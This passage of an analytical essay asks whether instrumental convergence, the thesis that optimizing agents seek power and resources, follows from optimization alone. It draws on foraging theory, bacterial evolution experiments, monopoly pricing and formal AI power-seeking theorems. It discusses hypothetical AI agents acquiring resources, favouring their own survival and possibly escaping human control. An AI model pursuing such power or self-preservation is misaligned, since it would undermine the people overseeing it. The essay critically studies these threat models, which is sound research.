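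The post also shows that a model can predict a pattern without correctly explaining it. In most texts a few words are very common and most are rare, in a regular pattern known as Zipf's law. Benoit Mandelbrot derived the pattern in 1953 by assuming that language is optimally efficient. Two years later Herbert Simon derived roughly the same pattern without optimization, by assuming that a writer occasionally adds a new word and otherwise repeats old ones in proportion to how often they have already appeared. So we can't tell from the pattern alone whether anyone optimized. The post concludes that people who explain something as optimization have to show that optimization is happening, which seems right, though it's a demanding standard for researchers who study states.

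Schoemaker's paper drew more than two dozen commentaries. Martin Daly answered in his title, "Natural selection doesn't have goals, but it's the reason organisms do". The title of Keren's later reply, *Optimality as an epistemological organizing principle* (1993), places the principle in the scientist's knowledge instead. Philippe Mongin raised a problem about optimizers that actually calculate. Searching for the best option takes time and effort, so an optimizer should also find the best amount of searching. But that calculation takes time and effort too, and so does working out how much to spend on it, and so on. At some point the agent has to stop and follow a rule that it hasn't optimized. Mongin's later paper, *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, uses this regress as one of three topics for asking whether optimizing is always rational.

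The regress doesn't affect as-if models, since a bird that inherits a good feeding rule never has to choose how long to think about it. It is more of a problem for the idea that a powerful AI system will calculate the best plan, though such a system might still calculate well enough to find that resources are useful.

### What nobody borrowed

Some of the evidence is older than the borrowed models. In 1920, the ornithologist Eliot Howard described birds claiming and defending territories, more than forty years before Jerram Brown explained territories by weighing the benefits of defending them against the costs. In the early 1920s, Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe worked out the pecking order in flocks of hens by recording which hen pecked which. The journalist Ida Tarbell used documents and interviews, not Cournot's model, for her 1904 history of how Standard Oil took over its competitors. None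 of them needed an optimization model to observe a struggle, but each had picked a case where there was one.

Some theories of power developed independently of economics. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a person's power as the means to obtain some future good, and argued that people keep seeking more of it because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. His argument is very close to instrumental convergence and predates Samuelson by three centuries. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist before Waltz, traced the struggle between states to a desire for power in human nature. His theory is also independent of the economists, but it supports instrumental convergence less because people who want power for its own sake are not seeking it as a means.

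All these theories are about people, but the appeal to four fields is supposed to show that the pattern goes well beyond people. AI theory has the least independent evidence of the four, since Omohundro was writing in 2008, before there were any capable general-purpose agents to observe.

### What shared ancestry proves

Waltz and Omohundro plainly started from economics, but biology has a better claim to have developed its optimization models independently. In 1930, well before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, the biologist Ronald Fisher explained that most species have about as many sons as daughters because, when one sex is rare, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren. Economics and biology therefore look like two partly separate sources of evidence, while international relations and AI theory look more derived from them.

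None of this shows that the assumption is false. Maynard Smith later remarked that game theory had turned out to be easier to apply to biology than to the economic behavior it was designed for. Fitness gives all the players a common scale, and because selection acts on them, the theorist doesn't have to assume that they are rational. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues that biologists can make good use of optimality models without first establishing adaptationism, roughly the view that natural selection is powerful enough to explain most traits on its own. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, report that advocates of these models say they assume that the traits they study have adaptive explanations, but not that the traits are optimal. Orzack and Sober think adaptationism is testable, and they describe the tests needed.

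A field can also borrow a method without adopting a particular conclusion about power. Maynard Smith and Price used game theory to study why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle their fights without serious injury. Their models favored animals that hold back unless an opponent escalates, so applying game theory does not always lead to a prediction of ruthless competition.

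## How much power-seeking follows from optimization alone?

The animals in Maynard Smith and Price's models optimize, but they hold back in fights. So assuming that an agent optimizes doesn't settle how much it will try to get. The common-cause hypothesis requires power-seeking to follow mostly from that assumption, with only modest help from facts about the environment. The reasoning that all four fields share is short enough to check.

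An animal with more stored food can do whatever it could have done with less, and perhaps other things too. The same seems true of a firm with more cash, a state with more soldiers and an AI agent with more computing power. Suppose that every option in a set *S* also belongs to a larger set *T*, and that *u* is how highly an option scores on the agent's objective. Then

max of *u* over *T* ≥ max of *u* over *S*

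because the best option in *S* is also in *T*. That is the whole proof. It holds for every objective, so it looks like just what instrumental convergence needs.

This result is very weak, though, because "at least as good" includes "exactly as good". A diner who wants the soup gains nothing when the restaurant adds a steak. The proof also compares two sets of options without accounting for what it takes to get from the smaller to the larger. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that an ability is never a disadvantage if acquiring it requires no sacrifice, but that the same is true of birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena. It doesn't follow that a superintelligent AI will dance the Macarena.

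Tarsney reaches a slightly stronger result by assuming that an expected-utility maximizer gets its goals from a random process that favors no outcome over another. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position with more gambles always lets the agent shift a little more probability toward whatever it prefers, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will take some small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

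Tarsney admits that these results may look trivial, and that in real choices one set of options rarely contains the other, because most actions rule something out. For example, a bird that puts on fat for the winter takes off more slowly when a hawk appears. When neither set contains the other, which position is more powerful can depend on what the agent values. In a four-outcome version of Tarsney's example, one position lets the agent veto an outcome, and chance then picks evenly among the other three. A second position lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0 should take the veto, which guarantees it 1 instead of an expected 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 should take the second position, which gives it an expected 1/2 instead of 1/3.

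### Two doors

To compare options that don't nest, we have to assume something about what agents are likely to want. Suppose door A leads to a room where the agent can choose among three outcomes, and door B leads only to a fourth. The agent knows its own values, but we don't, so we treat the value it puts on each outcome as an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

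Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and door A leads to three of them, so a maximizer picks door A three times in four. An agent that picks its final outcome by rolling a four-sided die also goes through door A three times in four, and so does an agent that always heads for the worst outcome. The maximizer's choices therefore don't show that maximizing makes an agent more likely to keep its options open.

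Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make a similar comparison using Pac-Man, where the player can run into a ghost and die or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Maximizers with most utility functions choose a fruit, and an agent that picks one of the three endings at random usually gets a fruit too. They count this as a strength because it lets their theorems cover many agents that don't optimize. They also note that choosing a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that tosses a coin between the two doors picks door A only half the time.

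*How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) credits satisficing to a 1955 paper by Herbert Simon. A satisficing agent can end up choosing either door. Suppose it accepts anything above a level of 0.5 and looks behind door B first. Half the time it finds something acceptable there and never looks behind door A. Otherwise, it has to go through door A. With a level of 0.2, it would pick door B four times in five.

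| How the agent chooses | Chance of door A |
| --- | --- |
| Takes the best of the four outcomes | 75% |
| Takes the worst of the four outcomes | 75% |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 75% |
| Takes the first outcome above 0.5, searching in random order | 75% |
| Takes the first outcome above 0.5, starting with door A | 87.5% |
| Takes the first outcome above 0.5, starting with door B | 50% |
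| Tosses a coin between the doors | 50% |

Every agent in the first four rows picks door A 75 percent of the time, whether or not it optimizes, because it treats the four outcomes alike and three of them are behind that door.

Optimization does make a difference when somebody locks door A. The agent that rolls a die gets 0.5 on average whether or not the door is locked. The maximizer's average falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so it has a reason to give up some value for a key. If using door A reduces the value the agent gets by *c*, the chance that the maximizer still picks it is 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. This chance is 65 percent when *c* is 0.1, about 50 percent at 0.25 and 27 percent at 0.5. So the maximizer will give up some value to keep its options open, which is closer to what people mean by seeking power, but a moderate loss removes its tendency to favor door A.

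To favor door A, the maximizer must also be able to choose among the three outcomes behind it. If a roulette wheel picks the outcome instead, the maximizer compares the average value of the three with the value of the outcome behind door B, and picks door A half the time. Gallow proves more generally that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires of this kind are as likely to favor one as the other.

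### Counting outcomes

The example also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Suppose the three outcomes behind door A are the same car in red, blue and green. An agent that doesn't care about color treats them as one outcome, so it picks door A half the time. We could also reverse the original result by describing door B in more detail. If we split its outcome into ten versions that differ only in the wallpaper, and give each version its own random value, a maximizer picks door B ten times in thirteen.

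Thorstad raises this problem for the theorems about reward-maximizing agents, which treat shutdown as a single state. Suppose we replace that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, each a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. By the same counting, most agents will enter Dreamland and stay there. If a defender of the theorems accepts this, AI developers have an easy way to make their agents harmless. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but it implies that the number of states poorly predicts what the agent would do.

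Counting options can also favor behavior that hardly anyone would call power-seeking. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the agent commits to a complete plan at the start, all but one of its possible plans begin with roulette. An agent with random goals will therefore probably play and risk death, even though Bostrom lists survival as a convergent goal.

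Biologists and economists mostly avoid this problem because they specify the objective. A biologist who assumes that a bird maximizes its surviving offspring doesn't have to ask what a bird with random goals would do. Counting arguments therefore belong mainly to AI theory, where the objective is unknown, and not all four fields share the assumption behind them.

### The price of another option

Most options take effort or resources to get, and another way to reach the same goal may take less. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of someone who wants to fly to San Francisco. A $20,000 ticket would get them there, but so would a $400 one. So a means has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. According to the article, a broad strategy such as acquiring resources probably passes this test, while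 a narrow one such as mining them with pickaxes may well fail it.

The doors show how quickly extra options can lose their value. Suppose an agent has to buy options before it finds out what they are worth to it. On average, *n* random values between 0 and 1 leave *n* + 1 equal gaps. The best value has one gap above it, so its average is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1). One option is worth 0.5 on average, the best of three is worth 0.75, and the best of four is worth 0.8. A fourth option therefore adds only 0.05, and a tenth adds less than 0.01.

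If each option costs 0.01, the agent should stop at nine. If the price falls to 0.0001, it should stop at 99, only eleven times as many. These numbers depend on values being spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent looking for something rare and enormously valuable would keep buying for much longer. But if each option is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that distribution has a finite average, the gain from one more option shrinks toward zero, so at any fixed price the agent should eventually stop buying.

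However, resources can do more than add alternatives. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible (a standard example in AI theory) can turn extra metal into extra paperclips, and the millionth is worth as much to it as the first. According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. This can be true even of an agent that seems to want very little. An agent whose only goal is to keep a button pressed could build a fortress around the button, then use the energy of another star to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

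The button example is a good argument that a modest goal is not enough to make a maximizer stop, though a satisficer that accepts 0.999 would stop. Arbital also makes an exception for agents that lose utility for their impact on the world, provided they can complete all their goals with limited effort in a limited region. In Gallow's example, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because doing so would delay the milk.

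Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe cases where gaining resources involves no lasting loss. They define a "free lunch" as a way of gaining resources that needs none to start with, and a "cheap lunch" as one that eventually replaces whatever it uses, as solar panels do. They then prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, it can take such a lunch there, using only resources it has left idle, without doing any worse by its own goals. They admit that their theorems will seem trivial to people who already find Omohundro's arguments obvious. It is harder to know how often such lunches are available in the world.

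Gallow argues that we can't know that acquisition would have only small downsides for a superintelligence without knowing something about its desires, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want. Gallow is replying to people who expect small downsides because a superintelligence would be so capable, but the argument applies equally to people who expect large ones.

An agent also has to sort through its options, and it may do this badly. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize in economics for working out how to divide money optimally among investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Sturm report a comparison of this rule with 14 optimizing methods, including Markowitz's own, in which none of them consistently earned better returns. The optimizing methods had to estimate from ten years of data how the investments would perform, and their estimates were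 too uncertain for the extra calculation to consistently improve returns. With 50 investments, Markowitz's method would need 500 years of data to outperform equal division. The one-line proof is about the best option in a set, which the agent may not pick.

### When fewer options help

In the game of chicken, two drivers, Ann and Ben, speed toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The table gives Ann's payoff first, then Ben's.

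| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Ann drives straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to swerve or drive straight, she expects 1.5 whatever she does. Now suppose she pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Ben can see it, so she can only drive straight. Ben will get 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves, and Ann gets 3. She does better because she has fewer options. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army can make a similar commitment by burning the bridge behind it, because an enemy who sees the smoke knows the army can't retreat and will have to fight.

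This doesn't refute the one-line proof, which assumes that everything else stays fixed, including what Ben does. Whichever way Ben drives, Ann does at least as well with a steering wheel as without one, but throwing the wheel away changes how Ben drives.

An extra option can help or hurt a driver. Ann won because she had more options than Ben, since she could throw away her wheel. But if Ben knows that she keeps a spare wheel under her seat, she has one more option and he has less reason to swerve. Commitment is also risky, since the drivers crash if they both throw away their wheels at the same moment.

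Even information can harm an agent when other people respond to what it will do with that information. Gallow imagines programmers who can predict an AI's choices perfectly. They have already given it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would later hand one back, and none if they didn't. If the AI learns the prediction before choosing, it has nothing to gain by handing one back, so it won't. The programmers will have predicted this and given it none. If it doesn't learn the prediction, handing one back would be good evidence that it already has 100. On one standard theory of rational choice, it should give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, then hand one back and finish with nine.

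An agent that seeks power, in the sense of being able to bring about many outcomes, doesn't necessarily have a reason to take power away from anyone. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and won't defer to each other.

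### What each field has to supply

The part of a power-seeking result that comes built into an optimization model is that an optimizer has no reason to turn down an extra option if the option costs nothing and nobody reacts to it. To get from there to an agent that goes out and acquires power, a theorist needs further premises:

- Extra options are worth more than it costs to get them, keep them and sort through them.
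- The agent's wants are not soon satisfied.
- Other agents don't respond in ways that cancel the gain.
- If the objective is unknown, there is a neutral way to count outcomes, and it favors the positions that we would call powerful.

How much power an agent seeks depends on facts that don't follow from the assumption that it maximizes something. Biologists have to find out whether more food still leads to more offspring once they account for the energy and risk of death involved in getting it. For economists, a good deal depends on what rivals do when a firm grows, and for scholars of international relations, on what neighbors do when a state arms. AI theorists have to say something about which goals training produces, because a count of possible goals depends heavily on how they describe the outcomes.

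That is more than a few modest facts about the environment, and it makes the common-cause hypothesis harder to defend in its simplest form. Four fields that shared only the assumption of optimization could easily have disagreed about power. But modelers can choose the further premises for convenience, as the group selection modelers did with the migrant pool. To make the equations easier to solve, a biologist might assume that fitness always rises with energy, or an economist that rivals don't change their behavior. The model would then lead to power-seeking whatever real animals or firms were like, and the optimization assumption would be only one of the reasons.

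## Do evolutionary models discover resource-seeking or assume it?

Biologists usually choose the objective before they build the model, so they don't have to count possible goals. But if they model an animal that maximizes its energy intake, and the modeled animal looks for energy, they have learned nothing about real animals. To tell whether biologists discovered resource-seeking or assumed it, we have to separate a model's assumptions from its results.

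### When to leave a berry bush

An optimality model in biology has the same three parts as the model of the commuter. The biologist specifies the strategies an animal could follow, the constraints on them (such as how fast it can eat) and a currency, a measurable quantity that stands in for fitness. An animal's descendants are hard to count in a short study, so researchers who study feeding mostly use energy gained per minute.

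The best-known model of this kind is Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, from 1976. An animal feeds in a patch, such as a berry bush, where food gets harder to find the longer it stays. Then it spends some time traveling to the next patch. Suppose that after *t* minutes in a patch it has gained 10*t*/(*t* + 1) units of energy. It gains 5 units in the first minute, 1.7 in the second and 0.8 in the third, and it never quite reaches 10. If each trip takes *T* minutes, its average rate of gain is

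*R* = 10*t* / ((*t* + 1)(*t* + *T*)) = 10 / (*t* + *T*/*t* + 1 + *T*)

The rate is highest when *t* + *T*/*t* is smallest, which happens when *t* is the square root of *T*. So if the next bush is four minutes away, the animal should leave after two minutes. At that moment it is gaining 1.11 units a minute, which is also its average over the whole cycle of feeding and traveling. In general, an animal should leave when its rate of gain falls to the average for the habitat, a result known as Charnov's theorem.

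| Travel time (minutes) | Best time to leave (minutes) | Energy taken, out of 10 | Average gain per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.40 |

The biologist built energy-seeking into this model by choosing the currency, so no observation of a feeding animal can confirm energy-seeking through the model. The model does predict when the forager will leave, and a real animal may not match that prediction. The forager also leaves some food behind, a third of it when the trip takes four minutes, because even a pure energy maximizer gains more by spending its time elsewhere than by taking everything within reach.

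The theorem works equally well for gains other than energy. Geoffrey Parker applied it to male dung flies, treating each female as a patch and the eggs a male fertilizes as the gain. The biologist chooses whether the modeled animal seeks energy or fertilizations, and the mathematics is the same for both.

### Most animals stay too long

*Optimal foraging*, an early review that Charnov co-wrote, concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, found that many studies had confirmed the theorem's qualitative predictions, such as that animals prefer richer patches and stay longer in them. But in 23 of 26 studies, the animals' leaving times differed from the theorem's numerical predictions. On average, they stayed too long in 19 of these studies, left too early in two, and made both errors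 about equally often in the other two. Seven further studies also contradicted the numerical predictions, but Nonacs couldn't tell in which direction.

The results varied widely. In one experiment, 11 of 12 starlings behaved as predicted, while in another, bluegill sunfish stayed between 4 and 157 percent too long on average. Wolfe reports in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time to move* that the theorem describes human behavior in basic laboratory foraging tasks.

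Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, proposed that animals stay at a feeding site longer than would maximize their energy intake because they satisfice, meaning they try to get enough energy rather than the most possible. Suppose an animal has an hour left to feed. It expects to gain 2 units of energy a minute where it is and 3 elsewhere, and moving uses 30 units. It can expect a net gain of 150 units if it moves and 120 if it stays, so an energy maximizer moves. But the animal's estimates may be wrong. If it needs 30 units to survive, it will get enough by staying even if the real rate is 75 percent below its estimate, but by moving only if the real rate is no more than 67 percent below. An animal that wants to be sure of getting enough therefore stays. If it needs 90 units, it can tolerate a rate 25 percent below its estimate if it stays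 and 33 percent below if it moves, so it moves.

By Carmel and Ben-Haim's count, 19 of 26 studies fit this model, four fit Charnov's and three fit neither. Nonacs's review had already included 24 of the 26, so the count isn't a separate body of evidence. Carmel and Ben-Haim also couldn't measure how much energy the animals needed. They argued that the animals probably needed little, partly because they had plenty of food or a controlled diet, and none died during the experiments.

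The satisficing animal in this model still maximizes a score, but the score is its margin for error instead of its energy intake. Carmel and Ben-Haim say that this margin has fitness value. Nonacs and Dill argued in 1993 that satisficing, as an alternative to optimal foraging, was either trivial or a special case of it, and this model seems to be a special case. The change of score still affects resource-seeking, because an animal that maximizes its margin for error will pass up extra energy to make sure it gets enough.

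An optimizer could also have a simpler reason to stay too long. With a four-minute trip, leaving a minute late lowers the average gain by 3.6 percent, but leaving a minute early lowers it by 10 percent. An animal that can't time itself accurately should therefore err on the side of staying.

Nonacs's explanation was that real animals do more than collect energy. He simulated foragers that could starve or meet a predator, using the same backward calculation as for the small bird that needed two units of fat. Each trip between patches carried a 5 percent chance of death, and the longer a forager had been in a patch without meeting a predator, the less likely it was that one was hiding there. Optimal foragers stayed in patches longer than Charnov's theorem predicts. They also kept their energy reserves below the maximum they could carry, although the model included no direct penalty for being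 heavy.

The choice of currency matters more for instrumental convergence than whether animals leave on time. When energy is the currency, more is always better by assumption. When survival is the currency, energy is a means to it, and whether the animal should keep collecting energy depends on the predators. The small bird should feed until it has its two units and then hide. So a richer model can produce a result about resource-seeking that its builder didn't put in. In Nonacs's simulations, foragers stopped before they were full.

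### Spandrels and wasps

Nonacs may be right about predators, but the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had objected to this kind of repair in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists make the same mistake with organisms when they divide an animal into traits, invent a purpose for each, and invent another when the first turns out to be wrong. They said biologists seldom consider that a trait might be a by-product of something else or a result of chance.

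Parker and John Maynard Smith replied to such critics in 1990 that optimality models test our understanding of the constraints on evolution and aren't meant to demonstrate that natural selection produces optimal solutions. If a prediction fails, the biologist has misunderstood the constraints or the currency and can learn by finding out which. This is a sensible way to study starlings, but a successful prediction can't support optimality if a failed one never counts against it. The foraging literature therefore provides no evidence that organisms optimize.

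Orzack and Sober wanted to test optimality itself. Their 1994 paper separates three claims about a trait: that natural selection played some part in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is enough to explain the trait and the trait is the best of the available alternatives. Adaptationists make the third claim about most traits above the molecular level. Qualitative tests, such as whether animals stay longer in richer patches, can support only the second claim, and they leave much room for judgment. One book reported that a set of insect sex ratios met the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

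Orzack and Sober propose a two-part test. The model's numbers have to match the data by ordinary statistical standards, and individuals have to match the prediction equally well. Without the second part, a model could pass because the average matched its prediction, even if nearly every animal differed from it. Orzack and Sober looked through hundreds of studies and found only two sets that allowed such a test.

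In the first test, female digger wasps could either dig a nest or enter one that another female had dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the prediction, and individual wasps didn't differ significantly from each other, so the behavior passed. The model didn't fit wasps of the same species in Michigan. In the second test, researchers bred 12 strains of a parasitic wasp and recorded the proportion of sons each produced in different situations. Most strains shifted in the predicted direction, but the proportions didn't match the predictions and the strains differed from each other. Selection had influenced the sex ratios, but they weren't optimal. Orzack and Sober suggested collecting 40 or 50 tests like these. If 45 out of 50 traits passed, they would accept adaptationism.

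### Does selection make maximizers?

Optimality models need such tests because natural selection doesn't always produce maximizers. Sickle-cell disease is the standard counterexample. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. Suppose (with invented numbers) that everyone with one copy survives childhood, 80 percent of those with no copy do, and nobody with two copies does. The variant will settle at one-sixth of all copies of the gene in the population. At that point only 28 percent of newborns have the best combination, a single copy of the variant, and selection can't raise the figure because parents with one copy each often have children with none or two.

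Competition can also make everyone worse off. Forest trees grow tall trunks to avoid being shaded by their neighbors. If they all stayed half as tall, each could get about the same light with less wood, but a taller mutant would then spread. Selection favors trees that take light from their neighbors even though the forest as a whole gains nothing, much as in an arms race.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove exactly when population genetics justifies treating organisms as maximizers. His theorems link equations for changes in gene frequencies to a problem in which an individual chooses the strategy that maximizes its fitness. If every individual uses an optimal strategy, selection changes no gene frequencies, and no available alternative would spread if a mutation produced it. Grafen also proves that if both conditions hold, every individual uses an optimal strategy.

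The sickle-cell population meets the first condition but not the second, because a gene that gave the same protection without causing disease would spread. But that mutation may never occur, and the theorems don't imply that it will. They describe a population in which selection can make no further improvement, but they don't show that populations reach that state.

The philosopher Samir Okasha, who has criticized Grafen's project on such grounds, asks in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) when it is legitimate to treat an evolved organism as an agent with a goal. His main condition is unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits have evolved to contribute to a single goal. A bird's wings, eyes and appetite mostly meet this condition, since they all help it survive and breed. Some house mice have less unity of purpose because they carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype,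 which spreads at the expense of their other genes. A male passes it to about 90 percent of his offspring instead of the usual half, though mice that inherit two copies often die or are sterile. A species or a population usually has even less unity of purpose, because its members compete with each other.

Grafen and Okasha therefore give biologists a better reason than convenience to use optimization models. But the justification is conditional and concerns fitness. Grafen's theorems don't imply that fitness increases with energy, territory or any other resource.

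### Bacteria that take more

Some evidence of resource-seeking doesn't depend on an optimality model. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor, in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move one percent of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold and runs out of glucose. To compare the evolved bacteria with their ancestor, they thaw a sample of the ancestor, mix the two and measure how much each grows. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria doubled roughly 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor. One population had also begun to consume citrate, a chemical in the flasks that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

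The researchers got these results by counting colonies on a plate, without assuming that the bacteria maximize anything. Twelve populations independently became better at turning limited sugar into more bacteria, which is good evidence that selection favors this when food is scarce and shared.

Better competitors don't always take more for themselves, though. The ecologist David Tilman grew two species of algae together with a limited supply of silicate, which they need for their shells. One species won partly because it could keep growing at a lower concentration of silicate than the other. It kept using silicate until there was too little for the other species to replace its losses.

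Experiments on territory come closer to what people usually mean by competition for resources. In 1969 John Krebs removed six pairs of great tits from a wood near Oxford. Within three days, four new pairs had moved in, many of them from nearby hedgerows, where great tits raise fewer young. Krebs could conclude, without a model of optimal territory size, that the birds in the wood had been keeping others out of better territories.

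### Viruses that take less

Selection can also favor losing abilities. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA from a virus called Qβ into a test tube, together with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new copies. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times, shortening the interval to five minutes by the end. Only the molecules that had copied themselves quickly were likely to be in the next sample. Since the experimenters supplied everything else, the RNA no longer needed the genes for infecting a bacterium or building a virus. Short molecules take less time to copy, and by the last transfer the RNA had lost 83 percent of its original length and could no longer infect bacteria.

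These molecules had much less power than their ancestors, and selection had favored the loss. The test tube is an extreme environment, but something similar happened in Lenski's flasks. All 12 populations soon lost the ability to grow on ribose, a sugar that the flasks didn't contain. Later tests showed that the loss gave the bacteria an advantage of one or two percent, so the ability hadn't merely decayed from disuse. The same bacteria became better at using glucose, and an account of the experiment that mentions only this gain leaves out part of what selection did.

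Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) studied restraint in viruses that infect *E. coli*. They kept bacteria and viruses in plates with many small wells and used a robot to transfer samples into fresh plates. The viruses could migrate only between neighboring wells in one treatment and between any wells in another. Two kinds of virus evolved. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when both were in the same well, but prudent viruses were more productive when they had a well to themselves.

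With unrestricted migration, rapacious viruses took over, since they kept arriving in wells that still had plenty of bacteria. With restricted migration, prudent viruses dominated. A rapacious virus that used up its own hosts could only move next door, where it was likely to find that its relatives had done the same. The viruses were the same species in both treatments and competed for the same food, so the pattern of migration alone determined whether selection favored taking more or taking less. (The models of group selection depended on migration in much the same way.)

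Self-preservation, the first of Bostrom's convergent goals, has exceptions. Some *E. coli* kill themselves when a virus infects them, before it can multiply and spread to their neighbors. In experiments, selection favored this suicide only when the virus was present and the bacteria were partly mixed.

### Whose resources?

One bacterium that divides every 20 minutes will have about a billion descendants after ten hours, if the food lasts. The lineage has then acquired about a billion times as much matter as the original bacterium contained, but no single bacterium has more than the first one did or can do anything the first one couldn't. When people say that bacteria expand to consume all available resources, they are describing the lineage, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about agents, each of which gathers resources to use for its own goal.

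*The Selfish Machine* uses domestication to answer Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for dominance. It argues that what competition favors depends on who or what does the selecting. According to the paper, people and their livestock account for more than 96 percent of all mammalian biomass. Cattle are one of the most successful lineages of large mammals ever, yet cows have very little power over what happens to them. They owe their numbers to farmers, who bred them to be docile. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that the danger would be serious if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

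Biological evidence also fits poorly with the "widely different final goals" in the definition of instrumental convergence. If we treat organisms as maximizers, they all maximize roughly the same thing, fitness. A million species that compete for food would then show that one objective leads to resource-seeking in many environments, not that many objectives do. We could instead treat what animals seem to want as their final goals, and those do vary. But a hungry starling probably wants food for its own sake. It isn't pursuing food as a means to having offspring, even if it evolved to want food because food leads to offspring.

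Biology still supports part of the thesis. Lenski's experiments with bacteria show, without assuming optimization, that selection can repeatedly favor better use of a scarce resource. This is a reason to expect systems that copy themselves and compete for a common supply to acquire resources. It is weaker evidence about an agent built and given a goal, and Kerr warns that changing where organisms can move may reverse the result.

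Krebs's great tits are better evidence about agents, since each bird took a territory for its own use and kept others out. A territory is also useful for several things, including food and nesting sites. But nearly every great tit needs those same things in spring, so the birds that moved into the wood weren't seeking territory in pursuit of very different goals.

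## Do economic models discover that firms seek power or assume it?

Economists have proposed several objectives for firms, including profit, sales and managers' careers. If firms with different objectives all sought market power, they would fit the definition of instrumental convergence better than great tits do. Market power is the ability to keep a price profitably above cost. It is much narrower than power in general, but a firm that has it can do things its competitors can't.

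### What a monopoly is worth

Suppose that a town will buy *Q* units of a product when the price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, and that each unit costs 20 to make. If many firms compete, a firm that charges more than 20 loses its customers to a cheaper rival. The firms sell 80 units between them at a price of 20, and none makes a profit. A firm without rivals can choose any point on the demand curve, and its profit is

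(100 − *Q*)*Q* − 20*Q* = 80*Q* − *Q*²

Profit is highest when *Q* is 40. The monopolist then charges 60 and earns 1,600, so a profit maximizer that faces competition would pay up to 1,600 to exclude its rivals.

In 1959 the economist William Baumol proposed that managers of large firms maximize sales revenue, as long as profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. In this town, a monopolist of that kind sells 50 units at 50, taking in 2,500 and earning a profit of 1,500. It has a reason to exclude its rivals, since all the competing firms together take in only 1,600. If it only has to break even, it too would pay up to 1,600 to exclude them, though it would have to sell fewer than 50 units once the payment exceeded 1,500.

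A cooperative owned by all of its customers would pay nothing. Its customers already pay 20 when firms compete. If it charged more, they would be paying the extra profit to themselves, and some of them would stop buying.

| Seller | Units sold | Price | Profit | Most it would pay to exclude rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing firms together | 80 | 20 | 0 | |
| Monopolist that maximizes profit | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
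| Monopolist that maximizes sales | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Monopolist owned by its customers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

This result can be derived without observing any firm. It applies the earlier one-line proof that an optimizer does at least as well with a larger set of options, and uses a demand curve to calculate how much the extra options are worth.

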